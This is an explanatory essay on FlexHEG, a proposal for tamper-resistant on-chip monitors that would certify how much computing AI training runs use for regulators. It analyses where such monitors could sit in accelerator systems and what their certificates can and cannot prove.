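# Can an on-chip monitor see all the computing that AI rules depend on?

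## AI accelerator systems and the proposal to put a monitor inside them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the large matrix calculations of AI. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Developers train their largest models on thousands of these chips at once, and some governments now impose legal duties based on the amount of computing a training run uses. Regulators currently learn that amount from the developers. Since 2024 a small group of researchers has proposed a technical check on these reports. They would put a trusted processor beside or inside each accelerator, enclose both in a protective casing, and have the processor sign statements about what the accelerator has done. The proposal is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG.

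### Why rules count computing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why so many proposals regulate AI through computing, when regulators could also target training data, algorithms or finished models. A large training run is detectable because it needs physical infrastructure and a great deal of electricity. Governments can use export controls and licences to keep advanced chips from particular buyers. Computing can also be counted, usually in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total for a training run roughly indicates how capable the model may be. A rule tied to the amount, place or use of computing is called a compute-based control.

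The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of the main thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also covered clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold to define a frontier model and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.

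Ansari's main complaint about the European and federal American rules is that they rely on self-reported figures. Neither included an independent technical way to confirm that a reported total is accurate or that the developer disclosed every relevant run. The thresholds themselves are a separate problem, because a developer can transfer abilities from a larger model into a smaller one, or shift computing from training to when the model answers, and end up with a more capable system than its training total suggests. A monitor on the chip would not fix that, because the problem is what the law counts, but it might give the regulator a count that does not depend on the developer's word.

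If a current accelerator sustains 10^15 operations per second during training (an assumed round figure), the 72 accelerators in one of Nvidia's large racks would take well over four years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations and more than forty to reach the Californian threshold of 10^26. To pass these thresholds within three months, a developer would need about 18 such racks for the European one and about 180 for the Californian one. The training runs that these rules target therefore require many machines working together, and the connections between the machines matter as much as the chips.

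### Inside a GB200 NVL72 rack

The rack in that example is the GB200 NVL72, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses to illustrate a modern AI data centre. The liquid-cooled system fills one or two cabinets. Its 18 compute trays each hold two GB200 boards, and each board carries two Nvidia Blackwell-generation accelerators, one Grace CPU (a general-purpose processor) and two network interface controllers (NICs). The system therefore has 72 accelerators, 36 CPUs and 72 NICs. Nine NVLink switches, separate from the compute trays, connect all the accelerators to one another.

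| Part | What it holds or carries |
|---|---|
| Accelerator | The matrix calculations themselves |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside each accelerator | Model weights, intermediate results, and the gradients from which training corrects the weights |
| Host CPU | The programs, or kernels, that the accelerator is to run |
| NVLink and its switches (the scale-up network) | Very fast traffic among the accelerators of the rack |
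| NICs and the backend network (the scale-out network) | Traffic between racks during a run, over InfiniBand or Ethernet |
| Frontend network, with its own switches | Traffic with the internet and with storage, including saved copies of the weights |
| Baseboard management controller and its separate network | Power readings and other data on the physical state of the machine |

During a training step, the host CPU sends kernels to the accelerator, which reads weights and data from HBM, multiplies them, and writes the results back. A large model does not fit on one chip, so accelerators in the same rack pass partial results to each other over NVLink, often many times within a step. Racks working on the same model then combine their gradients through the NICs. The system periodically saves a snapshot of the weights over the frontend network.

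These paths differ greatly in capacity. For the H100, an older Nvidia accelerator, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second between chip and HBM, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes per second over the PCIe connection to the wider network. NVLink can carry about seven times as much data as the PCIe connection, and the memory link more than twenty times as much, so most of the data movement in a run may never reach a NIC. The management controller can report that a board draws full power, but the weights and gradients do not pass through it.

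This layout makes rules about training hard to check. From moment to moment, a single accelerator does much the same matrix multiplication whether the model is enormous or small. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a monitor needs to measure how data moves between accelerators before it can support any statement about the run as a whole.

### From davidad's concept to the 2025 reports

FlexHEG began as an idea of the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. In his original version, every device would enforce a public set of rules on its own, and several states would agree on the rules and any changes to them. No device would need to report to an authority, and nobody would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the design, Dalrymple says the owner must be able to trust the hardware never to leak or alter the owner's data, whatever later updates arrive, and the governing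 authority must be able to trust it to block forbidden computations, whatever the owner tries. He wanted the rules to be changeable as often as every ten minutes, so that the mechanism could also be used in an emergency. Changes would arrive over a one-way link that lets data in but not out.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), a short memo, called for engineering work on the idea. It required that there be no feasible way to bypass the check and still use the chip, and that rule-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. The design had four layers: a secure processor that decides whether a computation complies, the inputs it needs for that decision, tamper detection with a means of disabling the chip, and a power source that keeps the protection running if external power is cut. The memo also promised that, because each chip would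 check itself, there would be no need for central chip registries, location tracking or human inspections.

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a policy paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), gives two reasons to build the monitor in hardware. The first is that software monitoring is easy to undermine without secure hardware underneath. The second is that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, still require far too much computation for the quantities of data in AI. In theory, such proofs would let a developer prove facts about a training run with cryptography alone.

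ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the fullest account of FlexHEG, a set of three reports dated April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Dalrymple, 2025) gives the overview. Petrie and Aarne wrote the technical volume. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers uses between states, where Aarne and Petrie expect the technology to have its most distinctive advantages. A domestic regulator can often use a cloud company as an intermediary, but rival states may have no third party that all of them would allow into their AI programmes.

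The overview drops much of the original vision, at least for early versions. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and many safety properties of advanced models are too vague for an automatic test, so some information has to reach human judges. Nobody could justify complete confidence in a new enclosure before it had been widely used, so occasional physical inspection is a practical necessity. Inspectors need to know where the devices are, which requires the registry that the memo had hoped to avoid. In their sketch of an international regime, Petrie and colleagues would probably also want to monitor the relevant chip factories. These additions change the device's purpose, making it one of several instruments in an inspection system.

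Because the registry is needed again, the device can no longer do the job alone.

### The guarantee processor and the secure enclosure

The guarantee processor takes measurements of the accelerator, which might include memory contents, kernels, network traffic, built-in performance counters or power draw. It checks them against a rule, and if the rule holds, it signs a certificate with a private key that never leaves the device. In some designs it works through an interlock, a component that data must pass through to reach or leave the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to be small, simple and open source, so that parties who distrust each other can all examine it. They suggest giving it roughly 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, enough to recompute the work of one of the chip's 192 main processing blocks as a spot check.

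For a run that spans many chips, the processors would pass receipts along with the data. If devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result, a combined receipt would record X + Y + Z. The final certificate may show only that the total is below some limit L, so the verifier would learn little else about the run.

The secure enclosure protects the processor, its key and the measurements. It could surround a chip, a board, a tray or a whole rack. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but they have more surface to defend, and technicians cannot open them for repairs without breaking the seal. Heat is also a constraint because one Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone interfered with it, while a tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion as it happens and erases the keys or permanently disables the accelerator.

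The strength of such casings is uncertain. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. They think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. According to a talk abstract from BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, traditional tamper protection has limits against an adversary with unlimited time and physical access.

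### Certifying past use and limiting future use

Petrie and colleagues use "prover" for the party that makes a claim about its computing and "verifier" for the party that checks it. The prover might be a company and the verifier a regulator, or two states might each play both roles.

A certificate about the past certifies, for instance, that a model was trained with fewer than a stated number of FLOP. It does not stop the prover from breaking the rule later and going without a certificate. With an enforced limit, the guarantee processor blocks a forbidden computation before it runs. One version uses licences that expire, so that an accelerator stops working unless the responsible authorities renew its permission. Enforcement requires much more of the hardware, because the processor must control the accelerator as well as measure it, and that control must keep working even if the owner openly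 refuses to cooperate.

That last condition depends on the type of adversary. A covert adversary will break a rule only if it expects not to be caught, while an overt adversary breaks it openly and accepts the consequences. For certificates about the past, Petrie and Aarne need to consider only covert adversaries, since a state that openly abandons a treaty has already revealed that it isn't complying. Tamper-evident casings and random inspections may then be enough, provided that interference with many devices would be detected. Evidence of tampering doesn't deter an overt adversary, so the device must disable itself before the attacker gains control.

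Covert adversaries vary in strength too. A company has to worry about whistleblowers, so it would probably confine any cheating to a few trusted employees, although the Volkswagen emissions scandal involved dozens. A state could assign hundreds of specialists, and it may have helped design or manufacture the hardware that is supposed to constrain it. For both, Petrie and Aarne ask for enough security to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, rather than perfect security. Ansari reaches much the same standard by analogy with nuclear inspections.

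### How far the hardware has come

The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. By April 2025 Petrie and Aarne could cite one FlexHEG prototype, which takes high-resolution power measurements. Their preferred design, with a processor in the NIC and a tamper-evident enclosure, was still a research plan with a budget of 10 to 100 million dollars. A year later Ansari placed both on-chip metering and FlexHEG certificates in the category "requires R&D", for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The power-measuring device is perhaps further along than that category implies, but it is only one component. As of late 2026, a complete guarantee processor in a secure enclosure around a data-centre accelerator still appears to be only a design.

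An on-chip monitor would not spread quickly even if a manufacturer began now. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the changes into the leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. If work started at the end of 2026, that displacement would happen sometime between 2030 and 2034. Adding parts to existing machines could be faster, perhaps two to four years if integration turns out to be easy.

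Nvidia's H100, which is already on sale, includes a related technology called confidential computing. This set of security functions protects data in use and lets the chip prove which firmware it runs, using a key fused in at manufacture. Ansari describes confidential computing as limited to work on a single GPU, and Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia did not claim it protects against sophisticated physical tampering.

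Location checks have moved faster. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional, unreleased software update that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that at the end of November 2026 Nvidia announced that certain cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its tracking technology. The Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track locations, was still a bill. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese report that credits The Register, says that the software collects data on power, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs the data with a certificate built into the GPU, and sends it to Nvidia's servers.

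If that description is right, signed measurements from accelerators are becoming a commercial product. The product still does much less than FlexHEG would. It is meant to establish a chip's location, the manufacturer runs the checking service, and these accounts mention neither a separate guarantee processor nor a count of training operations. Chinese regulators have already asked Nvidia whether such features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. The FlexHEG proposal requires open designs because of this kind of suspicion.

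Even if the engineering succeeds and every certificate is genuine, certificates for permitted work are not enough to show that a developer has trained no model above a limit. Petrie and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the certificates must cover all the workloads and their FLOP must add up to the full capacity of the data centres. This reasoning fails if data took a path that the monitor did not record, or if the developer had other machines that the verifier left out of the sum. Can a monitor at the accelerator observe every data path that matters, and what can its certificates prove when some of the work runs on devices, machines or sites without a monitor?

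## What it means to observe every relevant data path

Which data paths matter depends on the rule. Suppose a cable between two racks carries gradients during a training run. To check a limit on cluster size, the verifier only needs to know that the cable exists and which machines it connects. To check a cap on training compute, the verifier also needs to know how much computing produced the gradients.

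### Which paths are relevant to a rule

A data path is any route by which data or instructions reach an accelerator, leave it, or move between its parts. A path is relevant to a rule if data on it could make a certificate for that rule false. This working definition includes the paths that carry evidence. For example, the management network carries no weights, but it is relevant to a compute cap if the guarantee processor estimates FLOP from power readings that arrive over it, because a wrong reading would produce a wrong certificate.

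| Rule | Paths that matter most | What the monitor must learn from them |
|---|---|---|
| Training-compute cap | Every route by which earlier results can enter the run: NVLink, NICs, storage, outside data. Also the source of the FLOP count | How much computing lies behind each input |
| Cluster-size limit | NVLink, NICs, and any other device that could join two clusters | Which devices exchange data, and how fast |
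| Approved models only | The links that bring weights and kernels to the accelerator, and the HBM that holds them | Which model is running, and whether its weights have changed |
| No undeclared training | Kernels, HBM and traffic between accelerators, on every machine the prover has | Whether any of the work is training |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, list a wider range of possible rules, from compulsory risk tests to limits on military models. They argue that most of the verification work is the same for all of them, because the verifier has to find out which models, data and code the prover used, and can then test those. That seems right for the analysis, but where the monitor has to collect its information still depends on the rule. For example, the contents of HBM are central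 to checking a rule about approved models but nearly useless for checking a cluster-size limit.

Delay matters too. Petrie and Aarne think that delaying incoming data by even a few seconds could seriously hinder separate clusters from training one model in parallel, because the clusters would have to exchange data constantly. The delay might have to be months to hinder a series of runs in which each starts from the previous run's weights. A slow storage link may therefore hardly matter for enforcing a limit on cluster size, but it does matter for enforcing a compute cap.

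The verifier can also knowingly tolerate a small gap. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of unexplained data enter the system, provided the devices log the amount so that the total cannot build up unnoticed.

### Five meanings of "seeing"

When someone says that a monitor can see a path, they may mean that it has access to the data, mediates the path, gives accurate readings, can interpret those readings, or keeps a record. A monitor can do some of these things without the others.

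The weakest claim is access, which means that the monitor can read the data. Nvidia's hardware lets third-party devices read HBM directly, so a guarantee processor in a spare PCIe slot might be able to read the weights this way. However, Nvidia's current version of confidential computing blocks such reads.

Mediation means that all data must pass through the monitor. The device in the PCIe slot does not provide mediation, because accelerators can exchange data over NVLink without going through the device. An interlock is designed to provide mediation.

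Readings are truthful if they match what happened. When the device in the PCIe slot reads HBM, the data pass through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated prover might be able to falsify the data. They have a similar worry about the server's management module, which is easy to replace with a trusted version but sits off the main data path.

Understanding means inferring from the readings what work the chip is doing. Power draw is hard to falsify without physically changing the machine, but it is only indirect evidence of that work. Kernels are far more informative, provided the accelerator executes the ones it receives. The prover could also declare what each operation is, and the guarantee processor would check the declarations. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most valuable breakthrough to aim for, and estimate that developing a language for the declarations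 and a system to check them would take about 20 person-years.

Finally, the monitor may or may not keep a record. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a list of kernels might amount to 10 kilobytes per second for one accelerator. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte per second, so no single device could store the whole history. Records are useful partly because the verifier can periodically run better classifiers over old logs. A covert adversary who passes today's check could then be caught later, but only through data that the monitor read at the time.

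### Encrypted traffic, a sampled buffer and a chip's own counter

Suppose all traffic leaving a server passes through an interlock, but software on the accelerator has already encrypted it. The interlock has access to the bytes and mediates the path, so it can accurately record how many bytes went where and when, but it can't determine whether they were weights, gradients or answers to users. That record may be enough for a cluster-size limit, but it can't show that only approved models ran.

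The verifier is better off if the guarantee processors control the encryption. In a protocol that Petrie and Aarne sketch, the prover first declares which devices will send data to which. Each guarantee processor then creates a key for its outgoing traffic and sends it only to the approved receivers. This way the processors know which devices can read the data, and they can check that a message came from another guarantee processor. By Petrie and Aarne's order-of-magnitude estimate, encrypting all NVLink traffic this way would take computing equal to about 3 percent of an H100's capacity, and encrypting all HBM traffic about 11 percent. Outsiders see only encrypted data whether or not the guarantee processors control the encryption, so the verifier needs to know where the encryption happens and who holds the keys.

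An easier version of the interlock only reads a buffer that the data pass through, and does no encryption. Petrie and Aarne ask for a buffer large enough for the guarantee processor to read a small fraction of the traffic, so most of the data pass through the component unread. If the processor reads a random fraction f of the blocks, and a forbidden transfer fills k blocks, the chance that it reads at least one of those k blocks is 1 − (1 − f)^k. At f = 1 percent, the chance is 1 percent for a single block, 63 percent for 100 blocks and over 99 percent for 500.

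This calculation assumes that the prover can't predict the sample and that the processor detects a forbidden block when it reads one. If so, sampling works well for large transfers, such as a model's weights, but badly for a short list of instructions. The buffer can still count every byte, so a certificate of traffic volume could be complete even when a certificate of the contents is only probabilistic.

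The third case is a FLOP counter built into the prover's own accelerator. The guarantee processor can read the number, compare it with a limit, sign it and store it. It is clear what the number means, but whether it is correct depends on the accelerator. The guarantee processor's signature proves which device issued the statement and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the counter was right. Petrie and Aarne list physical tampering to reset a counter among the threats.

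An interlock does not remove this problem. It lets the verifier treat the accelerator as a black box for data entering and leaving, but a compute cap also requires a count of the operations inside. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can obtain this count from counters, kernels, power draw or some other method. The verifier can make a false count harder to sustain by comparing several of these sources, and the guarantee processor can help by recomputing a random part of the accelerator's results. Baker and colleagues address the problem through the chip's own software. Their on-chip methods require secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and disabling it must leave evidence.

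### The comparison with a reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force, gave the name "reference monitor" to a check that nobody can avoid. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but feared that a legitimate user might write a program to reach information above his clearance. The report proposed that a reference monitor check every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do.

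They set three requirements for the mechanism that carries out this check. It must be tamper-proof. It must always be invoked, with no group of programs exempt unless those programs meet the same standards. And it must be small enough that people can be sure their analysis and tests of it are complete.

In FlexHEG, the secure enclosure addresses the first requirement, the interlock addresses the second, and the small, open guarantee processor addresses the third. The 2024 memo's requirement for a check that nobody could bypass is Anderson's second requirement applied to a single accelerator.

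One of Anderson's examples shows how a system can fail even when its check is sound. On the HIS 635, a computer of the time, a hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But for input and output, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. If the operating system is counted as part of the security mechanism, the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. An interlock on the NIC could leave a verifier with a similar choice. It may check the scale-out network perfectly but miss data moving over NVLink. If the verifier trusts the accelerator to report on NVLink, the trusted part of the system becomes much larger and harder to audit.

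In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the second requirement its usual name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. AI training runs often stop and restart. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or between eight and nine times a day. A monitor that misses the minutes after each restart would regularly miss part of the run, including the reloading of saved weights onto the machines.

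Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss recording a breach instead of preventing it. Their example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the damage will show. They thought this approach rarely suited computers, because a clever attacker can erase the traces that software leaves. A tamper-evident enclosure is meant to leave physical evidence, as the cabinet does, because someone has to damage the enclosure to reach the processor.

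The comparison fails when the rule extends beyond the monitored system. The Air Force wanted to protect particular information on a particular computer, and unrelated calculations on another machine did not make that information less safe. A compute cap or a ban on undeclared training applies to all the prover's machines, so the prover can break it using only unmonitored chips. Complete mediation on every monitored accelerator would not detect this.

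The owner's role is different too. Anderson's concept did not cover physical security, identifying users, protecting communications or making sure that the hardware worked. The Air Force could handle these because it controlled the computer and was concerned about the users. In compute verification, the party under suspicion usually owns the building, the cables and the accelerators, so these matters are among the hardest for the verifier.

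A reference monitor also decides on one access at a time, but a compute cap permits every individual multiplication and limits only the total. The verifier therefore needs the history of the work, possibly from thousands of devices, as well as a correct decision at each one.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that it is hard to prove that a system meets a negative requirement such as "no unauthorised use", because designers must show that they have anticipated every threat. They added that concentrating on mechanisms logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the whole system. Even an excellent on-chip monitor could create false confidence if people took its certificates as evidence about machines it does not observe.

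### Five premises behind a certificate

Baker and colleagues avoid this mistake by dividing verification into four tasks. The verifier checks that the prover declared its work accurately, that the declared work obeys the rule, that known computing clusters did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden clusters. If all four hold, compliance follows logically. The argument for trusting an on-chip certificate can be set out in the same way. Consider a certificate that at most a stated number of FLOP went into a model. To rely on it, a verifier has to accept five premises:

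1. The verifier knows all the relevant paths, and they all pass the monitor.
2. The monitor's readings are true.
3. The readings show what work the devices did.
4. The verifier has joined the records from all the devices that contributed.
5. No contributing work ran on unmonitored hardware.

In this invented example, the cap is 100 units of 10^24 FLOP each, and the developer presents a certificate for 80 units. Only one premise fails in each row.

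| Premise that fails | What happened | Units certified | Units actually used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paths | Results of an earlier 40-unit run on the same chips came back over a link outside the monitor | 80 | 120 |
| 2. Readings | Some chips did 75 units but their counters showed 50; the others did 30 | 80 | 105 |
| 3. Meaning | The chips did 110 units, and the monitor wrongly classed 30 of them as inference | 80 | 110 |
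| 4. Joining | Two data centres each did 80 units for the same model, and each has its own certificate | 80 and 80 | 160 |
| 5. Unmonitored work | Machines without a monitor did the first 35 units, and the weights then arrived over a monitored link | 80, plus an input of unknown history | 115 |

A missed path or a false reading makes the certificate wrong. The other failures can leave a certificate that is true but too limited for what the verifier needs. One such failure is mistaking training for inference, the use of a finished model. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who attributes 80 percent of a data centre's computing to inference when the whole centre is working on one training run. Suppose an honest developer does 80 units of training and 30 of inference, and must show that training stayed below 100. A cautious monitor that couldn't tell the two uses apart would certify only that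 at most 110 units went into training, just as it would if all 110 had.

If the records are not joined, each data centre's certificate may be accurate for its own share but leave out the rest of the work. Joining them carelessly causes overcounting. If two devices pass results back and forth and each adds the other's total to its own, they count some work twice, and an honest developer may appear to exceed the cap. Petrie and Aarne's FLOP log avoids this by listing each source separately.

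The importance of the last premise depends on how much the certificate is meant to cover. In the example, the monitor recorded the arrival of weights whose history it had not recorded. The verifier can ask where they came from and refuse to accept the total until the developer explains. Good coverage of paths can therefore support a claim about one named model even when some hardware has no monitor. It can't support the claim that the developer trained no other model above the cap, because a run entirely on unmonitored machines need not send anything through a monitored link. To check that claim, the verifier has to look for the machines themselves.

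A verifier should be less confident that all five premises hold than that any one of them does. If it is 95 percent sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 77 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest that when a prover can choose how to cheat, the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest of their subgoals, because a rational prover will cheat there. On that view, raising the chance of detecting tampering from 90 to 99 percent achieves little if the chance of discovering undeclared machines is only 20 percent.

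Baker and colleagues point out that even that estimate can be too optimistic, because a prover might combine small violations of different kinds. In the example, suppose the check on readings and the search for unmonitored machines each miss violations smaller than 15 units. A developer with 80 certified units could then hide 14 more from each check and reach 108. For a goal with two parts, they suggest setting the threshold for each part at half the threshold for the whole. In the example, the two checks together must not be able to miss more than the 20 units between the certificate and the cap, so each would have to detect anything above 10.

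Some useful certificates need fewer premises. A developer might want to prove that it ran an agreed safety test on a particular model, or that a customer's answers came from the promised model. The verifier would still need true readings from the devices involved and a way to interpret them, but would not have to know what the developer's other machines were doing.

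## What a monitor can see from each position in the system

The first three premises behind a certificate, about paths, readings and what the readings mean, depend on where the guarantee processor sits. It can read almost everything if it sits close to the arithmetic circuits, but only the accelerator's manufacturer can put it there. Other companies could install it further out, where more of the data would bypass it.

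### Six possible positions

Petrie and Aarne discuss positions ranging from the accelerator chip to the server's management module. The table compares them from the verifier's point of view, assuming that the guarantee processor works and that nobody has broken its enclosure.

| Position | What it can read | What it misses | Could its readings be false? | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
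| Processor on the accelerator chip | Memory, counters and incoming commands | Work on other chips | Yes, through altered firmware or a flaw in the chip | Accelerator manufacturer |
| Processor in the HBM | Weights, gradients and stored results | Values that never leave the main chip | Unlikely, but the accelerator may store data in a form the monitor can't interpret | Memory and accelerator manufacturers |
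| Interlock on or beside the chip | Everything that crosses the connections it covers | Operations inside the chip | Unlikely for traffic; operation counts still depend on the chip | Accelerator manufacturer |
| NIC | Scale-out traffic, and HBM on request | NVLink and the CPU's direct link to the accelerator | Unlikely for traffic; more likely for memory | NIC maker and data-centre operator |
| PCIe add-in device | HBM on request | Traffic between accelerators, and changes between reads | Yes, by any component between it and the memory | Operator, and the manufacturer if the chip blocks such reads |
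| Management module | Power and board condition, perhaps HBM | Traffic between accelerators | Yes, because it is off the main data path | Operator and server maker |

The management module is the easiest to replace because on many servers it plugs in as a separate card. A fault in it is also less likely to slow a training run. For both reasons, it is a reasonable place for a first version of the monitor that reads little besides power. To learn about the model, the monitor would have to read HBM over PCIe and would face the same difficulties as any other add-in device.

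### Processors on the chip and in its memory

Nvidia's accelerators already contain small general-purpose processors (Petrie and Aarne cite 10 to 40 per chip) that could do the monitoring. Some of them make up the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver software on the host CPU and can reach every part of the chip, including the memory controllers. A monitor there would need new firmware but no new hardware, and an attacker would find it very hard to alter signals that never leave the chip.

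However, the manufacturer controls that firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, reports that at startup the driver sends the control software to the accelerator, and the GPU System Processor runs it only after a separate security processor has checked Nvidia's signatures. An outside group therefore can't add a monitor without Nvidia's signature. If Nvidia wrote one, outsiders would struggle to confirm what it did, because the surrounding design is proprietary. The verifier also can't rely on the signature alone, because physical interference can defeat the check on chips that lack protection against it.

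Baker and colleagues think on-chip monitoring could offer the most transparency of any technical method, because every other method has to infer the chip's behaviour from outside, but they are pessimistic about its security. The same chip would run the work and check it, so stronger security may slow the chip or delay a product. Hardware experts told them that chips are easier to secure when a dedicated region handles only security, but that Nvidia's system processor has many other duties. They also cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies.

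A manufacturer can fix some of these flaws with new firmware, but flaws in the hardware usually last as long as the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A verifier who relies on today's on-chip processors would therefore be trusting a large, closed component that might be impractical to repair.

A manufacturer could instead add a dedicated guarantee processor to its next chip design and publish the plans for that part alone. Every chip made from the design would include it, so nobody could divert a batch before the processor was added. This solution depends on the manufacturer and would take years to reach data centres.

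HBM is also an attractive place for a monitor because all leading accelerators need it, it is difficult to make, and it holds the state of the workload. A processor inside it could take snapshots or recheck part of the accelerator's results. Today's HBM has little or no programmable computing ability, although manufacturers such as Samsung are trying to add it.

### Reading the accelerator's memory from outside

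Direct memory access (DMA) lets one device read or write another's memory without the computer's processor managing each transfer. AI systems already use DMA heavily. For example, GPUDirect RDMA lets a NIC fetch gradients directly from HBM and send them to another machine. A guarantee processor in the NIC or in a PCIe slot could read weights the same way. Each tray in an NVL72 rack has eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be empty.

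The components between the guarantee processor and the memory might falsify the data that the processor reads. An authenticated connection would let the processor detect changes made in transit, but the accelerator, whose memory controller translates the requested address into a physical location, could still send a false reply. A verifier who distrusts the accelerator therefore can't treat a memory read as an independent observation of the accelerator.

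Reads from outside the chip also cover only a sample of its memory traffic. Even if the guarantee processor used the H100's whole PCIe connection, it could copy only about 4 percent of the traffic between the chip and its HBM, and the H100 would have no PCIe capacity left for its own work.

Confidential computing is a more immediate obstacle because it protects a customer's data from whoever operates the machine, and so blocks third-party devices from reading HBM. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) confirms that the block remains in Blackwell. With confidential computing switched on, GPUDirect RDMA stops working, and data bound for another machine has to go through the host CPU. Nvidia also deliberately disables kernel profiling and fine-grained timing in this mode because they might leak protected data, so a verifier would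 lose those sources of evidence as well.

A new standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), may remove part of this obstacle. It lets a customer admit a particular PCIe device, such as a NIC, to the protected environment and give it encrypted direct access. A guarantee processor might gain access in the same way. Asad and Grunseid mention TDISP only as a future direction because the hardware and drivers they tested did not support it. TDISP also would not prove that the accelerator itself can be trusted.

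### How an interlock works

Data has to pass through an interlock, so the interlock doesn't need to request it. Suppose accelerator A has finished computing gradients that accelerator B needs, and each has an interlock inside its own secure enclosure. The prover has already declared that A may send to B, and the two guarantee processors have exchanged keys.

1. Accelerator A writes the gradients to a buffer in its interlock.
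2. The guarantee processor records their size, time and destination. It may also read a sample of the contents.
3. It attaches a log of the operations that contributed to the data so far.
4. The interlock encrypts the gradients and adds an authentication code, which will reveal any change.
5. Ordinary cables and switches carry the encrypted data. The prover can delay or lose it on the way, but can't read it or alter it unnoticed.
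6. B's interlock checks the code and decrypts the data. Its guarantee processor adds A's log to its own, and the gradients continue to accelerator B.

Programs arriving from the host CPU would pass through the interlock too, so the guarantee processor could record the instructions along with the data.

Petrie and Aarne say that an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box because, whatever happens inside, the accelerator can use only data that came through the interlock, and its results can affect other machines only by going back out through it. A verifier can therefore check which devices communicated, or how much data a run took in, without understanding or trusting the accelerator's internal design. Manufacturers could keep more of their designs secret, and engineers could adapt the monitor to a new chip more quickly.

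The argument requires all data entering or leaving the enclosure to pass through the interlock. Petrie and Aarne draw one accelerator with one connection, but a real accelerator has several, including NVLink, PCIe and often a direct link to the CPU. Either each connection needs an interlock, or the enclosure must be large enough to contain the connections that lack one.

A verifier can't count the operations inside a chip it treats as a black box. If it distrusts the chip's counters, it can still calculate an upper limit from the chip's maximum speed. A chip that runs at most 10^15 operations per second can do no more than about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day. The actual number will be far lower if the chip spent much of the day waiting for data.

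Engineers could build the interlock into the accelerator chip, a small companion chip beside it, the HBM, or a separate network device. The closer the interlock is to the arithmetic, the more traffic it has to handle. Unlike a passive sensor, it also has to become faster with each generation of accelerators.

Petrie and Aarne favour the NIC because companies other than the accelerator's manufacturer can make it. Amazon, for example, fits its own NICs in its NVL72 systems, and its Nitro cards already use the network connection as a security boundary between customers. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 handles up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second and already has programmable processors and encryption hardware. But the large cloud companies have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, and Petrie and Aarne expect replacing these to be possible but costly.

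### The NVLink gap

A NIC interlock misses everything that the accelerators in a rack send each other over NVLink, which on the H100 has about seven times the capacity of the connection to the wider network.

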